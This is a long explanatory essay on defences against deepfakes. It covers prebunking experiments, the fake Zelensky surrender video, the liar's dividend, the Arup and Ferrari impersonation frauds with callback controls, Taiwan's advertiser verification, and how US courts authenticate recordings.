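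Without direct evidence, estimates of prebunking's effect on a whole platform depend on many assumptions. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulates prebunking on Twitter using the strongest result from the YouTube study, an effect of 0.13 for false dichotomies. The model assumes that this effect carries over to Twitter, lasts a month, and reduces sharing in proportion to susceptibility. The experiments on memory and on the imitation feed give reasons to doubt the last two assumptions, so the results are better read as an optimistic scenario than a forecast.

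### Fakes that use no technique

This training doesn't require people to judge whether AI made something. A false dichotomy is in the words, so it is still a false dichotomy when a flawless synthetic newsreader speaks them. Better image generators therefore can't make the lesson out of date.

Lessons in spotting visual flaws, such as extra fingers or odd shadows, go out of date. As generators improve, real and fake pictures look more alike, until viewers can't tell them apart and d′ reaches zero. Training can then only change the threshold for calling a picture fake. People who still look for flaws will find them as often in real pictures as in fake ones, so the lesson will only make them more suspicious of both.

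Technique training protects only against messages that use a manipulation technique. Suppose a synthetic video shows the finance minister calmly announcing that the banks will close tomorrow. The minister blames nobody, makes no contradictory claims and uses no emotional language. The announcement is fabricated, but a viewer who remembers all five training videos would find no technique in it to recognise.

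Guo and colleagues identified 13 groups of techniques, which cover more than 99.9% of the claims they studied. This doesn't rule out such a case, because one of the groups is fabricating information, which a viewer can't recognize without already knowing the facts. Emotional appeals, which are visible, appear in about 65% of the claims.

Wang and colleagues found that people spent longer on real tweets with negative emotional language and shared them more often, so a forger who avoids such language may reach fewer people. This is a real restriction on forgers who use only words, but a much weaker one on those who use realistic video, because the event shown can provoke the emotion. For example, invented footage of soldiers shooting at a crowd needs only a place and a date as its caption.

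Genuine footage of soldiers shooting at a crowd would look the same as a fake and cause the same outrage. If viewers have learned that strong emotion is a sign of manipulation, they may distrust both, and a government will find it easier to persuade them that the real recording is fake. The reminder that a persuasion technique doesn't make a claim false offers some protection against this, but it doesn't help viewers decide which video to believe. Prebunking can help with a calm, realistic fake only by warning about its particular claim, which someone has to anticipate.

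## Ukraine's warning of a fake surrender video, and what such warnings cost

On 2 March 2022, six days after Russia's full-scale invasion began, the Ukrainian government's Centre for Strategic Communications and Information Security warned on Facebook that a fake video might appear of President Volodymyr Zelensky announcing a surrender. The centre said the video would be made with machine learning and that such videos are "almost indistinguishable from real videos", in The Decoder's translation. According to Logically, a fact-checking company, the centre also said that Ukraine would not surrender, and Ukraine's defence intelligence service issued its own alert the next day.

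The video appeared on 16 March. It lasted about a minute and showed Zelensky telling his soldiers to lay down their arms (Michigan Public, 2022). Hackers placed it on a Ukrainian news website and ran a summary in the on-screen ticker of the television channel Ukraine 24. DFRLab's *Russian War Report* (2022) says the ticker claimed Zelensky had fled Kyiv. Snopes' *Bad Deepfake of Zelenskyy Shared on Ukraine News Site in Reported Hack* (2022) quotes the channel's Facebook statement that it had been hacked.

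Minutes later Zelensky posted his own video on Facebook, denying the surrender and calling the fake a childish provocation. Facebook and YouTube removed the fake, and Twitter removed copies that broke its rules, according to Wired's *A Zelensky Deepfake Was Quickly Defeated. The Next One Might Not Be* (2022).

### Why the fake failed

Several things could explain why the fake failed, including the warning, Zelensky's well-known official channel, the speed of his reply, and the poor quality of the video. Zelensky's face didn't match his body, he hardly moved, and the voice wasn't his. The BBC journalist Shayan Sardarizadeh, quoted by Fortune (2022), called it one of the worst deepfakes he had ever seen. Zelensky was also one of the most famous people in the world that month, which helped his reply spread and may have made the platforms act faster.

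All of these were present at once, so we can't tell from this case which of them mattered. We would need a comparison, such as the same fake without the warning or a better fake with it. Wired describes two other videos that offer rough comparisons. One, a deepfake of Vladimir Putin, circulated in the same week, and people recognised it as fake from the start. Wired mentions no official warning about it, so a bad fake may fail without one.

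The other video came from Myanmar in 2021. It showed a detained former government minister saying he had given cash and gold to Aung San Suu Kyi, the leader the army had overthrown. His face and voice were distorted, and many people thought the video was fake. Technical analysis never settled the matter, and the minister could not speak freely. So it isn't always quick to establish whether a low-quality video is fake, and it seems to matter a great deal whether the person shown is free to respond.

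If the fake had been flawless, Ukraine would have lost the advantage of its poor quality but kept the other three. A fast reply would still have helped. Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, tested fake scandal videos on 2,085 people and found that they substantially damaged politicians' reputations, but that journalists' fact-checks could reduce the damage. Speed matters more for a fake surrender than for a fake scandal. PsyPost describes an experiment in which the damage to a politician had mostly faded within a week, but a correction a week later would be too late for soldiers who had obeyed a false order to surrender. Samuel Bendett, who studies Russian military technology at the research organisation CNA, told Wired that a more professional video released during a successful Russian advance could have caused a lot of confusion.

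But Zelensky's reply was also a video. If fakes are perfect, a forger can respond with another video in which Zelensky says the denial was the fake. Both recordings would be equally convincing, and viewers would have only the accounts that posted them to go by. So a fast reply and the warning both depend on people knowing and trusting the official channel.

Even a video from the leader himself may not be enough. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, released a "proof of life" video, and some viewers doubted that it was real. Two days later he posted another from a café and held up his hand to show five fingers, since AI pictures were once notorious for giving people six. These details come from *Liar's Dividend*, a post on the blog of a shop called REMO since 1988, though *Liar's dividend* on Kris Yotam's wiki lists a New York Times report on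 the first video. Current generators can easily produce a hand with five fingers, and by showing his, Netanyahu encouraged viewers to judge the video by how it looked when he needed them to consider its source.

Many people already judge the source, though not always well. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, a 2026 study of Sudan, analysed comments on a tweet sharing an AI-generated recording connected with the country's army. In the comments, 37% expressed distrust of the source, 15.1% expressed support for the recording's subject, and only 10.3% mentioned AI. Most commenters rejected the fake, but largely because it conflicted with their politics, and people who reason this way would reject a genuine recording just as readily.

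### Warnings about a particular claim

Experiments on election rumours give better evidence on whether a specific warning works, although they used written claims instead of video. For *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation*, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2024) recruited 4,293 registered US voters before the 2024 presidential election. They assigned each person one of five false rumours, such as one about hacking. Half first read an article rebutting their rumour, and the rest read one about returning to the office. Everyone then read an article arguing for their rumour.

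Among people who had read the office article, average belief in the rumour rose from 4.89 to 5.32 on a scale from 0 to 10. Among those who had read the rebuttal, it barely changed, from 4.85 to 4.78. The warning therefore worked mainly by keeping the persuasive article from increasing belief in the rumour. A week later, belief was still measurably lower among those who had read the rebuttal, but the difference was smaller. Their confidence in the national vote count also held up better at first, but that benefit was no longer clear after a week.

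A language model wrote the rebuttals from official answers to questions about election security, and those that humans had reviewed worked no better than unreviewed ones. A model could therefore help in a crisis, when officials may learn of a rumour only hours before it spreads and have little time for review. However, the researchers had refined their instructions to the model in advance, and the official answers already existed, so a model can write a rebuttal quickly only if somebody has already established the facts.

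Carey, Fogarty and colleagues (2025), in *Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility*, tested whether such a warning works because it forewarns people that they may be misled or because it gives them facts that answer the false claim. In January 2023, they gave some of 2,030 Americans facts about election security from a federal agency, with or without a forewarning about politically motivated groups. Others read unrelated articles. The table shows the average share of participants who rated false statements about elections as accurate.

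| What participants read | Everyone | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated articles | 19.5% | 41.3% |
| Facts with a forewarning | 12.3% | 24.4% |
| Facts alone | 10.6% | 19.7% |

Both versions also made people better at recognising true statements, so they helped people tell true from false rather than just spreading doubt. But adding the forewarning brought no further benefit, and among Republicans it weakened the effect on belief in false claims. The facts alone had a clear effect on five of six broader measures of confidence and perceived fraud, while the version with a forewarning had a clear effect on none. This overstates the gap between the two versions, since a direct comparison found a statistically clear difference on only one measure. Fogarty suggests in the Lucy Family Institute's *‘Prebunking’ false election claims may boost trust in elections* that people who are told they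 might be misled can become more sceptical of the message itself.

Facts also helped in Brazil after the 2022 presidential election. In another experiment by the same team, they raised the share of people confident in the result from 56.6% to 63.4%, and from 20.0% to 28.2% even among the strongest supporters of the losing candidate, Jair Bolsonaro. The facts were presented with a forewarning, so a forewarning doesn't always prevent the effect.

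Ukraine's warning told people that a fake might come and stated that Ukraine would not surrender. The second part was unusual because the government was promising something about its own conduct, which it could control, rather than reporting a past fact. An election office can likewise promise never to change the voting date by video. Nobody can promise what a stranger's camera will record, so specific warnings work best against fake announcements.

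Such warnings are also open to abuse. A politician who knows that a damaging recording exists could warn that opponents are preparing a deepfake. When the genuine recording appears, it will seem to confirm the prediction.

### What a general warning does to real videos

Officials who can't predict a specific false claim may warn about deepfakes in general. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, tested the effects of such warnings in two online experiments from 2020. Some participants saw a video below a short warning that computers can now convincingly make people appear to say things they never said. The warning didn't say that the video itself was fake.

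In the first experiment, 1,396 Americans watched an actor playing a politician who proposed making doctors try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Half saw the real recording and half saw a deepfake of it. They then rated on a seven-point scale how strongly they agreed that the video was fake. The warning raised this rating by 0.5 points for the deepfake and 0.73 points for the real video. Participants couldn't tell the two apart with or without the warning.

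The second experiment used a genuine clip from 2002 in which Mitt Romney promised to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. All 1,925 participants in the analysis knew that he was a Republican, so the clip would have surprised many of them. The warning raised the share who thought the clip was a deepfake from 24.2% to 34.6%. It also lowered the share who agreed that Romney had ever supported access to abortion by 14.1 percentage points.

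In the first experiment, the share of viewers who called the deepfake a fake rose by 11.2 points with a warning. If these figures held for a general warning in a feed of 1,000 videos, 10 of them fake, a typical viewer would catch about one more fake and wrongly reject about 103 more real videos.

The effect would probably be smaller in a real feed, because participants saw the warning directly above the video, whereas people usually hear about deepfakes at some other time. Ternovski and colleagues also note that political deepfakes were uncommon in 2020, and that people who see many of them might react less to a warning. Most viewers in 2026 have heard of deepfakes, so one more warning may add little to their suspicion, though earlier warnings may already have raised it.

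False suspicion can seriously harm individuals. Ternovski and colleagues recount how police in Pennsylvania accused a woman of making a deepfake of high-school cheerleaders vaping. Forensic experts found no evidence that anyone had manipulated the video. The officer who arrested her had relied on what he called his "naked eye".

Other efforts against misinformation have the same problem. In autumn 2022, researchers showed 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong imitation Facebook posts containing fact-checks, tips on media literacy or news about misinformation. A control group saw none of these. Everyone then rated the accuracy of three true claims and two false ones on a four-point scale.

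In the US, a fact-check that named the politician responsible for a false claim lowered belief in false claims by 0.35 points and in true ones by 0.11, which is a reasonable trade-off. News about the spread of misinformation, the treatment closest to a general deepfake warning, lowered belief in both about equally, by 0.14 for false claims and 0.13 for true ones. Adding a reassurance that misinformation is rare didn't prevent the loss of belief in true claims. In Poland, the news without that reassurance made people worse at telling true claims from false ones. The Hong Kong results were unclear, perhaps because the participants were younger.

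When the researchers questioned the Americans again a week later, both the benefits and the harms had disappeared. One article about deepfakes probably doesn't make anyone permanently cynical. But people who read such articles every week don't have a full week to recover between them, and the researchers didn't measure the effect of repetition.

### Whether it pays to call a real recording fake

Greater public suspicion of video helps anyone caught on camera. The directors of Purdue University's Governance and Responsible AI Lab discussed this danger in an article for Brookings and helped run five experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants either read about or watched a video of a real scandal in which one of four politicians had made an offensive remark. They then saw either no response from the politician or an invented response that falsely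 dismissed the story as misinformation. In one version, the politician stressed that nobody can know what is true any more, and in another, the politician blamed political opponents.

Denying written reports raised support for the politician by about 0.2 standard deviations, a small to medium effect. In the first experiment, the share of people who said they would not support the politician fell from 44% to between 32% and 34%. Denials gained support even from members of the other party. They raised support more than an apology did, but not clearly more than a plain "I didn't say it".

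Video was much harder to deny. In February 2021, neither version of the denial helped a politician whose remark was on video. In November 2022, the version that blamed opponents helped by 0.14 standard deviations, but the other still didn't help. The researchers couldn't determine why the result changed. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes had fallen from 22% to 8%, but the second test also took place just after an election, when people may have been more willing to defend their own side.

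All of this happened before anyone could generate a convincing video by typing a sentence, so the results for video may well be out of date. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) provide a newer test, in which a politician responded to video evidence of a possible scandal with either a false claim of a deepfake or an apology. Participants who saw the false claim rated the politician's leadership ability higher than those who saw the apology. This is a warning sign, but the comparison favours the lie because a politician who apologises also admits the offence. The result might reflect the harm done by apologising as much as the benefit of lying.

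There is also a theoretical reason to expect denial to work better now. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the liar's dividend as a probability, namely the chance, as a reasonable voter sees it, that a genuine unsigned recording is fake. This depends on how common voters believe fakes are, and on how well any detector works. If π is the share of such recordings that voters believe are fake, s is the share of fakes the detector catches, and f is the share of real recordings it wrongly flags, then Bayes' theorem gives, for an unsigned recording that has passed the detector:

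P(fake, given passed) = π(1 − s) / [π(1 − s) + (1 − π)(1 − f)]

The table uses a hypothetical detector that catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of real recordings.

| Share of recordings voters believe are fake | Chance of a fake after passing the detector | Chance of a fake if detection fails |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | 5% |
| 30% | 4.3% | 30% |

In the first case, voters should give a politician's claim of "deepfake" about a 1 in 180 chance of being true. If fakes seem common and no detector works, the chance is almost 1 in 3. Voters don't calculate like this, and many will side with their party regardless. But the model shows why findings from 2021 are a poor guide to a world with undetectable fakes. It also shows why officials who exaggerate the number of deepfakes help liars, because the formula depends on how common people believe fakes are, even if the true number is much lower.

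### Denials of genuine footage in 2026

Iran's government cut off the internet during mass protests in January 2026, and little footage got out. Global Voices' *Iran’s internet blackout as media event* (2026) reports that defenders of the regime, in Iran and abroad, dismissed videos of the killings as "fake", "old" or AI-generated, although independent investigators had confirmed that the footage was authentic. In *Iran crackdown* (2026), for instance, Eurovision News Spotlight verified graphic videos from a Tehran morgue by comparing them with footage it had already confirmed, though it could not verify their sound.

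The denials were plausible partly because some of the material was false. DW's *Fact check* (2026) reported that AI-generated videos and recycled clips were circulating alongside genuine ones. Each exposed fake, including any made by well-meaning supporters of the protesters, gave the regime's defenders another example to cite.

People sometimes dismiss real footage as fake without a politician prompting them. After federal agents killed Alex Pretti in Minneapolis in January 2026, a genuine video surfaced of an earlier encounter between him and federal officers. Many people replying on social media insisted that it was AI, as Poynter (2026) describes. That same month, the White House had shared a photograph of an arrested protester, altered to add tears and darken her skin. When President Trump posted a photograph of Venezuela's captured leader, Nicolás Maduro, in handcuffs, journalists hesitated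 to trust it, and detection tools were of little help.

These cases show that people now routinely call genuine footage AI-made, but not how many others believe the claim. Someone who calls a morgue video fake may have persuaded nobody, or may have given thousands of people an excuse to ignore it.

### Naming a channel instead of urging doubt

The usual advice to the public is general caution. R Street Institute's *Voters Should Prepare for AI Deepfakes Targeting Election Process*, for example, recommends being suspicious of information that provokes an emotional response and checking it against several sources before sharing it. Checking sources is useful, but suspicion of emotional information applies equally to reports of a real massacre and a fake one.

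A warning could instead tell people where a genuine announcement will appear. In Ukraine's case, it might have read: "The president will announce any ceasefire on his official Facebook page and on national television at the same time. Unless you see it in both places, it has not happened." People would then know what to check. They wouldn't have to study anyone's face, and the warning wouldn't mention AI or give them a reason to doubt other videos. Requiring two channels also helps if hackers take over one of them, as they did with Ukraine 24's ticker. Governments that sign their media could add the signature as another check.

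The evidence for this wording is indirect. Carey and colleagues found that facts worked at least as well without a forewarning, and *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) reports that accurate information can have a lasting effect. Ternovski and colleagues proposed that future research test whether drawing attention to a video's source works better than a general alarm. None of the experiments described here used both real and synthetic videos to compare a warning that names a channel with one that urges doubt. Such a trial would be cheap, and election authorities have good reason to run it before they next write to voters.

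Perfect fakes wouldn't weaken this kind of warning, because people who follow it judge a video by where it appeared rather than how real it seems. The warning would fail if people couldn't reach the channel it relies on, as during Iran's blackout, or didn't trust whoever ran it. A trusted channel can also disappear. For example, the agency that supplied the facts for the American experiments has since stopped helping states respond to election misinformation.

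Such a warning also protects only the announcements that people want to make. Zelensky could tell Ukrainians where to find his real statements, but no government will use its official page to post footage of its own soldiers shooting protesters. If such footage appears elsewhere, trusting only the official channel would favour the government's denial. The warning therefore has to specify which announcements it covers, and people who want to know whether the shooting happened will need witnesses and other evidence.

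## The Arup fraud: checking a request instead of a recording

A government can tell citizens in advance which channel will carry its real announcements, and a company can do the same for payment orders. In January 2024 the engineering firm Arup lost HK$200 million, about US$25.6 million, because an employee in Hong Kong trusted a video call in which every other participant was fake. A phone call to head office would have prevented the loss without anyone having to spot the fakes.

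### How the fraud worked

In mid-January a finance employee received a message that seemed to come from Arup's chief financial officer in the UK. It said the company had to carry out a secret transaction, according to Kong in *‘Everyone looked real’*. Magramo reports in *British engineering giant Arup revealed as $25 million deepfake scam victim* that the secrecy made him suspect phishing, in which a fraudster sends a message while posing as someone trustworthy.

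The sender then invited him to a video conference. The Standard, reporting a police briefing, says four to six other people seemed to attend, including finance staff from headquarters whom he recognised. The fraudsters had faked all of them in footage recorded in advance, using video and audio available online. They had the employee introduce himself briefly but gave him no chance to talk with anyone. The fake finance chief gave instructions, and the meeting ended abruptly.

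The employee set aside his doubts because he recognised the faces and voices. Within a week he sent the money to five local bank accounts, in 15 transfers according to HKFP (2024). The fraudsters stayed in touch by instant message, email and one-on-one video calls, and also contacted several of his colleagues, according to Global News. He discovered the fraud about a week after the transfers, when he contacted headquarters. Police received a report on 29 January.

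Arup confirmed in May that it was the victim and said the fraudsters had not compromised any of its internal systems. Its chief information officer, Rob Greig, calls the crime "technology-enhanced social engineering" in the World Economic Forum's *‘This happens more frequently than people realize’* (2025). Greig later spent about 45 minutes making a live deepfake of himself with open-source software. The result wasn't very convincing, but the fraud against Arup had not required a live deepfake.

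### The check that came too late

The employee tried to resolve his suspicion before paying, but he relied on a video call arranged by the sender he suspected. An out-of-band check would have meant calling the finance chief on a number from Arup's own directory. The best time to do this was after the video call and before the first transfer, but he could also have called before any of the later ones. There were 15 transfers in all, averaging about $1.7 million each.

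Hong Kong's official advice after the fraud mixes this kind of check with detection. The Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to a legislator in June 2024, suggests asking a caller to turn their head and watching for anything abnormal. The request would have exposed Arup's pre-recorded executives, who couldn't respond, but a good live deepfake can turn its head. The reply also recommends phoning the person before sending money, which works however good the fake is. IFEC (2025), Hong Kong's investor education council, passes on police advice to agree on a secret code word and confirm transfers through several channels.

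### The question that stopped the Ferrari fraud

In July 2024 a Ferrari executive received WhatsApp messages about a confidential acquisition that seemed to come from the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna (Lepido, 2024, *Ferrari exec foils deepfake attempt by asking the scammer a question*). The messages came from an unfamiliar number, and the man who then called said the deal was too sensitive for his usual phone. He imitated Vigna's southern Italian accent convincingly and said the deal required a currency hedge, a transaction that protects against changes in exchange rates.

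When the executive said he needed to identify the caller and asked for the title of a book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, the caller hung up.

A scammer can use a voice model to copy how Vigna speaks without knowing what he said privately last week. But the executive asked his question only after he became suspicious, partly because he heard slightly mechanical intonations. The check therefore depended partly on detection, and a perfect clone would not have given him that clue. A company can avoid this weakness by requiring the check for every request of a certain kind, such as any payment to a new account, even when the caller sounds normal.

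### What each check relies on

| Check | What it relies on | How an attacker can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Calling back on a number already on file | The number reaches the real person | Take over the phone line or change the stored number |
| Approval by two people | The second person checks independently | Deceive both, or have the first vouch for the request |
| Limits and delays on new payees | Someone discovers the fraud during the delay | Keep the victim convinced, or use more accounts |
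| Shared code word | Only the right people know it, and they remember it | Find it in a message, or trick someone into saying it |
| Personal question | The answer isn't written down where others can find it | Research the person or read their messages |

Research helps an attacker most against code words and personal questions. Someone who has spent months reading a company's email may know which book the chief executive recommended, and will know the code word if anyone has emailed it. An attacker can also phone the real executive, pose as the employee and ask the same question. Research helps less when the employee calls the finance chief back, because an attacker who knows the phone number still can't answer calls to it.

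An attacker has to control the second channel to defeat a callback. One method is a SIM swap, in which a criminal gets a phone company to move someone's number to a different SIM card. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 971 complaints of SIM swaps. An attacker inside the company's network may also be able to read its chat system or edit its directory. The callback number therefore needs to be in a record that few people can change, and the callback should not go through the system that carried the request.

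Two approvers offer little extra protection if both attended the same fake meeting, or if the second signs because the first says the finance chief has approved the payment. The second approver has to make a separate call to check the request. In Arup's case, the fraudsters approached several employees, so a colleague might have confirmed the story in good faith.

Payment limits and delays reduce the damage even if everyone believes the fraudster. If Arup had limited total payments to each new account to HK$1 million for the first two weeks, five accounts could have received at most HK$5 million before the fraud came to light. But genuine new suppliers would have had to wait for larger payments, and the fraudsters might have prepared more accounts.

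Banks can also compare the name a payer enters with the name on the receiving account. This payee-name check can expose a fraudster who claims to be a known supplier but gives someone else's account number. But the names will match if the fraudster gives the account holder's true name, and a supposedly secret deal is a good excuse for asking the payer to send money to an unfamiliar company.

### Why skipped calls matter more than realism

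Suppose an impersonation is perfect, so every employee believes it. Company rules require a callback, but staff skip it with probability s. If they do call, the attacker controls the second channel with probability c. The fraud succeeds if staff skip the call, or if they make it and reach the attacker:

P(success) = s + (1 − s)c

If staff skip 10% of callbacks and the attacker controls the channel for 1% of the rest, about 11% of perfect impersonations succeed (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.109).

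| Callbacks skipped | Second channel controlled | Perfect impersonations that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 10.9% |
| 10% | 0% | 10.0% |
| 5% | 1% | 6.0% |
| 1% | 1% | 2.0% |

Halving the number of skipped calls would prevent about five frauds in every hundred attempts, while making the phone line completely secure would prevent less than one.

If the fakes are crude and employees believe only half of them, about 5.5% of attempts would succeed at a company that skips 10% of callbacks. At a company that skips 1%, only 2.0% would succeed even if the fakes were perfect.

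These probabilities are invented, and the formula assumes that realism doesn't affect how often staff skip the callback. Arup's experience suggests that it does, since the video call persuaded a suspicious employee to go ahead. If a convincing meeting raised the skipping rate from 10% to 30%, about 31% of attempts would succeed. Companies can guard against this by assigning the callback to someone who wasn't at the meeting and having their payment software hold the money until that person confirms the request. If two people each had to make the callback independently, and each skipped it 10% of the time, the fraud's success rate would fall to 2.0%.

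Attackers can also try more than one employee. If each attempt has a 10.9% chance of success, ten independent attempts have a 68% chance of at least one success. That assumes nobody warns their colleagues, although in most of the attempts an employee would learn from a callback that the request was fake. Requiring staff to report such attempts immediately would therefore protect their colleagues.

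Callbacks also avoid the base-rate problem that makes detectors unreliable when fakes are rare. If the request is genuine, the real finance chief confirms it and the company loses a few minutes.

### What the FBI's figures show

The FBI uses the term "business email compromise" for frauds that trick people into sending payments by impersonating a company's executives or suppliers, or by taking over their email accounts. It received 24,768 complaints about these frauds in 2025, with losses of $3.05 billion, or about $123,000 per complaint. Losses were $2.95 billion in 2023 and $2.77 billion in 2024. From 2023 to 2025 they rose only about 3%, while losses from all internet crime reported to the FBI rose by about two thirds.

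Only 135 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI, and they accounted for $30.3 million, or 1% of the losses. This is probably an undercount, because victims can't report AI they didn't notice. But criminals have long carried out this fraud with ordinary emails, and a callback works just as well against those. A company therefore has good reason to adopt the rule even if it never encounters a deepfake.

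The slow rise in losses might mean that payment controls are working, or that criminals have found easier victims elsewhere. The FBI's figures can't show which, because they count complaints from victims and leave out frauds that a callback prevented. They also don't show which victims had a callback rule or how many ignored it. A proper test would send staff realistic fake requests and record how often they called back, ideally comparing companies whose software enforces the rule with companies that rely on staff to remember it.

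There is better evidence that speed matters after a payment. In 2025 the FBI's recovery team asked banks to freeze stolen money in 3,900 cases, and the banks froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion involved (58%). These cases included other types of fraud and accounted for only a small part of the $20.9 billion in losses reported that year, so most victims can't expect to do as well.

One of the cases also shows that information about the receiving account can help identify fraud. In April 2025 a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to a fraudulent account. The month before, the FBI had asked for a freeze on the same account, after a home buyer in Missouri received false payment instructions for over $1.3 million. The receiving bank recognised the account and alerted the sending bank, which recalled the city's payment. The banks identified the fraud from the account's history,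 without judging whether any message or voice was real.

### Taiwan's rule for advertisers

Someone who sees a famous businessman recommending an investment on Facebook can't phone him to check. Taiwan has instead made online platforms verify who is paying for advertisements. Reuters investigated the policy using internal documents from Meta, Facebook's owner (republished by Carrier Management, 2025). A 2023 law required platforms to verify people who advertised financial products, and new rules in 2024 extended this to all advertisers. Regulators told Meta they would fine it $180,000 for every unverified scam advertisement. Meta's staff calculated that the fines could exceed its profit in Taiwan, and the company complied.

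Platforms also have to disclose who made an advertisement and who paid for it. The digital ministry issued the first penalty in May 2025, fining Meta NT$1 million (about $33,000) for two failures to disclose this information (Taipei Times, 2025).

The ministry told Reuters that scam advertisements about investments had fallen by 96% and those impersonating people by 94% in about a year. The identity check may not explain the whole fall, because Taiwan introduced it together with other measures, including a public reporting portal and AI software that scans advertisements. In June 2025 the ministry credited the scanning alone with cutting fake celebrity advertisements from more than 30,000 a week to fewer than 1,000 (Taipei Times, 2025). That is a fall of about 97%, as large as the one the ministry attributed to all the measures together.

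Meta's internal tests come closer to isolating the effect of verification. In the tests, verification immediately reduced scam advertisements by up to 29% in the markets that required it, including Taiwan and Singapore. It may deter more fraudsters over time, but the tests suggest that it accounts for well under half of the fall in Taiwan. The rest probably depends largely on software and people recognising scams, which becomes harder if the software relies on spotting fake faces.

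The tests also showed that when Meta blocked an unverified advertiser in Taiwan, its system showed the same advertisements more often in other countries. Staff concluded that verification would shift the harm to other countries unless every country required it. Meta estimated that verifying all its advertisers would cost about $2 billion and could reduce its revenue by up to 4.8%. It chose not to verify them all unless governments required it.

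Losses, which matter more than the number of advertisements, also seem to have fallen. Taiwanese police data show that fake-investment cases and losses have both dropped by more than 70% since August 2024, according to mashdigi's *Meta removed 780 million fraudulent ads in Taiwan!* The headline mistranslates the figure, which the article gives as 7.8 million. Meta warns in the article that fraudsters are turning to private messages in which they pose as acquaintances. Calling back on a known number protects a family from those messages, which an advertiser rule can't reach.

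Fraudsters still use advertisements. Meta removed 10.9 million scam advertisements in Taiwan between March 2024 and mid-July 2026, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs. That total is about 3.1 million higher than it was in December 2025. The number of removals depends on Meta's enforcement as well as the fraudsters' activity, so it doesn't show how many scams people saw.

Other governments are increasing pressure on social media platforms. In August 2026 Singapore's police announced that Facebook, Instagram and TikTok must check advertisers against government-issued records (Chee, *New moves tackling social media ads long overdue*, 2026). On 3 December the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta's handling of scam advertisements breaks EU law (AsiaOne, *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads*, 2026).

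### Where detection comes back in

A platform can identify an advertiser without deciding whether the famous face in the advertisement is real. But if it confirms identity by comparing a photograph on a document with a video of the applicant, it has to tell whether that video is real. Hong Kong police arrested nine people in August 2023 over a scheme that used stolen identities and AI face-swapping to apply for online loans. Perfect fakes would defeat this kind of check. Comparing a name with a government record confirms only that the person exists, not that the applicant is that person. The platform could avoid relying on the video by requiring an electronic identity card that signs with its own private key, or a visit to an office.

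A callback avoids this weakness as long as staff make it every time and rely on the number rather than the voice that answers. But it works only if the person they call knows the answer and has no reason to lie. Courts and journalists often have no such person to call, because the maker of a recording may be unknown and the person it shows may have good reason to deny that it is real.

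## Recordings in American courts: who must prove that evidence is real

A court often cannot confirm a recording by asking the person it shows, who may be dead, hostile or on trial. American courts instead expect the party offering the recording, called the proponent, to give some reason to think it is genuine. Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence sets how strong that reason must be in federal courts, and most states have a similar rule.

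### How a recording reaches the jury

Rule 901(a) requires the party offering a recording to produce only enough evidence to "support a finding" that it is authentic, for example that a video really shows the robbery it is supposed to show. The judge decides only whether reasonable jurors could conclude that the video is probably genuine. If they could, the judge will usually admit it, even if he has doubts himself. The jurors then hear the other side's witnesses and arguments and decide whether to believe the video.

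Rule 901 gives examples of acceptable proof, and National Law Review highlights three: a witness with knowledge, comparison with an item already shown to be authentic, and distinctive characteristics. The table adds other common methods and shows how a flawless fake would affect each.

| Route | What the proponent offers | Effect of a flawless fake |
|---|---|---|
| Witness who was there | Testimony that the video shows what happened | None if the witness is honest, though she may miss a small alteration |
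| Chain of custody | An account of who held the device or file, and when | None if the account is true and starts at the camera |
| Recording system | A manager's explanation of how the shop's cameras store footage | None unless someone swapped the file inside the system |
| Matching hashes | A technician's certificate that the copy matches the file on the device | The hashes match even if the file on the device is fake |
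| Distinctive characteristics | Someone who recognises a room, a tattoo or a turn of phrase | The fake contains the same details |
| Familiar voice | Someone who knows the speaker and identifies the voice | The cloned voice sounds the same |
| Comparison | An expert or the jury compares the item with a genuine sample | The two seem to match |

The first four routes depend on people and records, and the last three on how the recording looks or sounds. Voice identification is especially weak because a witness needs only to have heard the speaker before, in circumstances that connected the voice with that person, and listeners now mistake cloned voices for real ones most of the time.

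A chain of custody is stronger evidence that a recording is real, but courts rarely require a perfect one. A police officer who seizes a phone logs it, seals it and records everyone who handles it afterwards. If an entry is missing, the judge will normally still admit the recording and let the jury decide how much the gap matters.

In Iowa, a witness can authenticate a video by recognising what it shows. *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026) describes *State v. Amyda*, in which a woman received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she slept. She recognised her bedroom, her clothing, her body and a distinctive tattoo on the defendant's hand. Police never recovered the device that made the video or established the file's history. Iowa's Supreme Court held that her testimony was enough to authenticate the video, even though she hadn't witnessed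 the abuse, and upheld the conviction.

The opposite result would have let an abuser keep such a video out of court by hiding his phone. But someone with photographs of the room, the woman and the tattoo could make a synthetic video showing all three, and she would recognise them just as readily. In an article summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026), three legal scholars argue that the federal rules rest on the unstated premise that judges, jurors and lawyers can tell genuine media from synthetic well enough for the process to work.

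### The fake witness in Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield

In 2025 the plaintiffs in a California housing dispute, who had no lawyer, asked Judge Victoria Kolakowski to rule for them without a trial. Their evidence included videos in which a woman named Geri Haas seemed to give testimony. According to Legal Futures' *The next frontier of AI in the courts*, the judge found that the speaker sounded monotone and robotic, didn't pause where people normally pause, and moved her mouth out of step with her words.

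According to the judge's order, as quoted by EDRM, an organisation for specialists in electronic evidence, two of the videos had a looping picture and an expressionless face. A third exhibit seemed to show the real Haas, which gave the judge something to compare them with. At a hearing on 12 June, one of the plaintiffs, Maridol Mendones, said that some witnesses shown in the suspect evidence were dead or that she could not contact them. This added to the judge's suspicion, and in July she ordered the plaintiffs to explain themselves.

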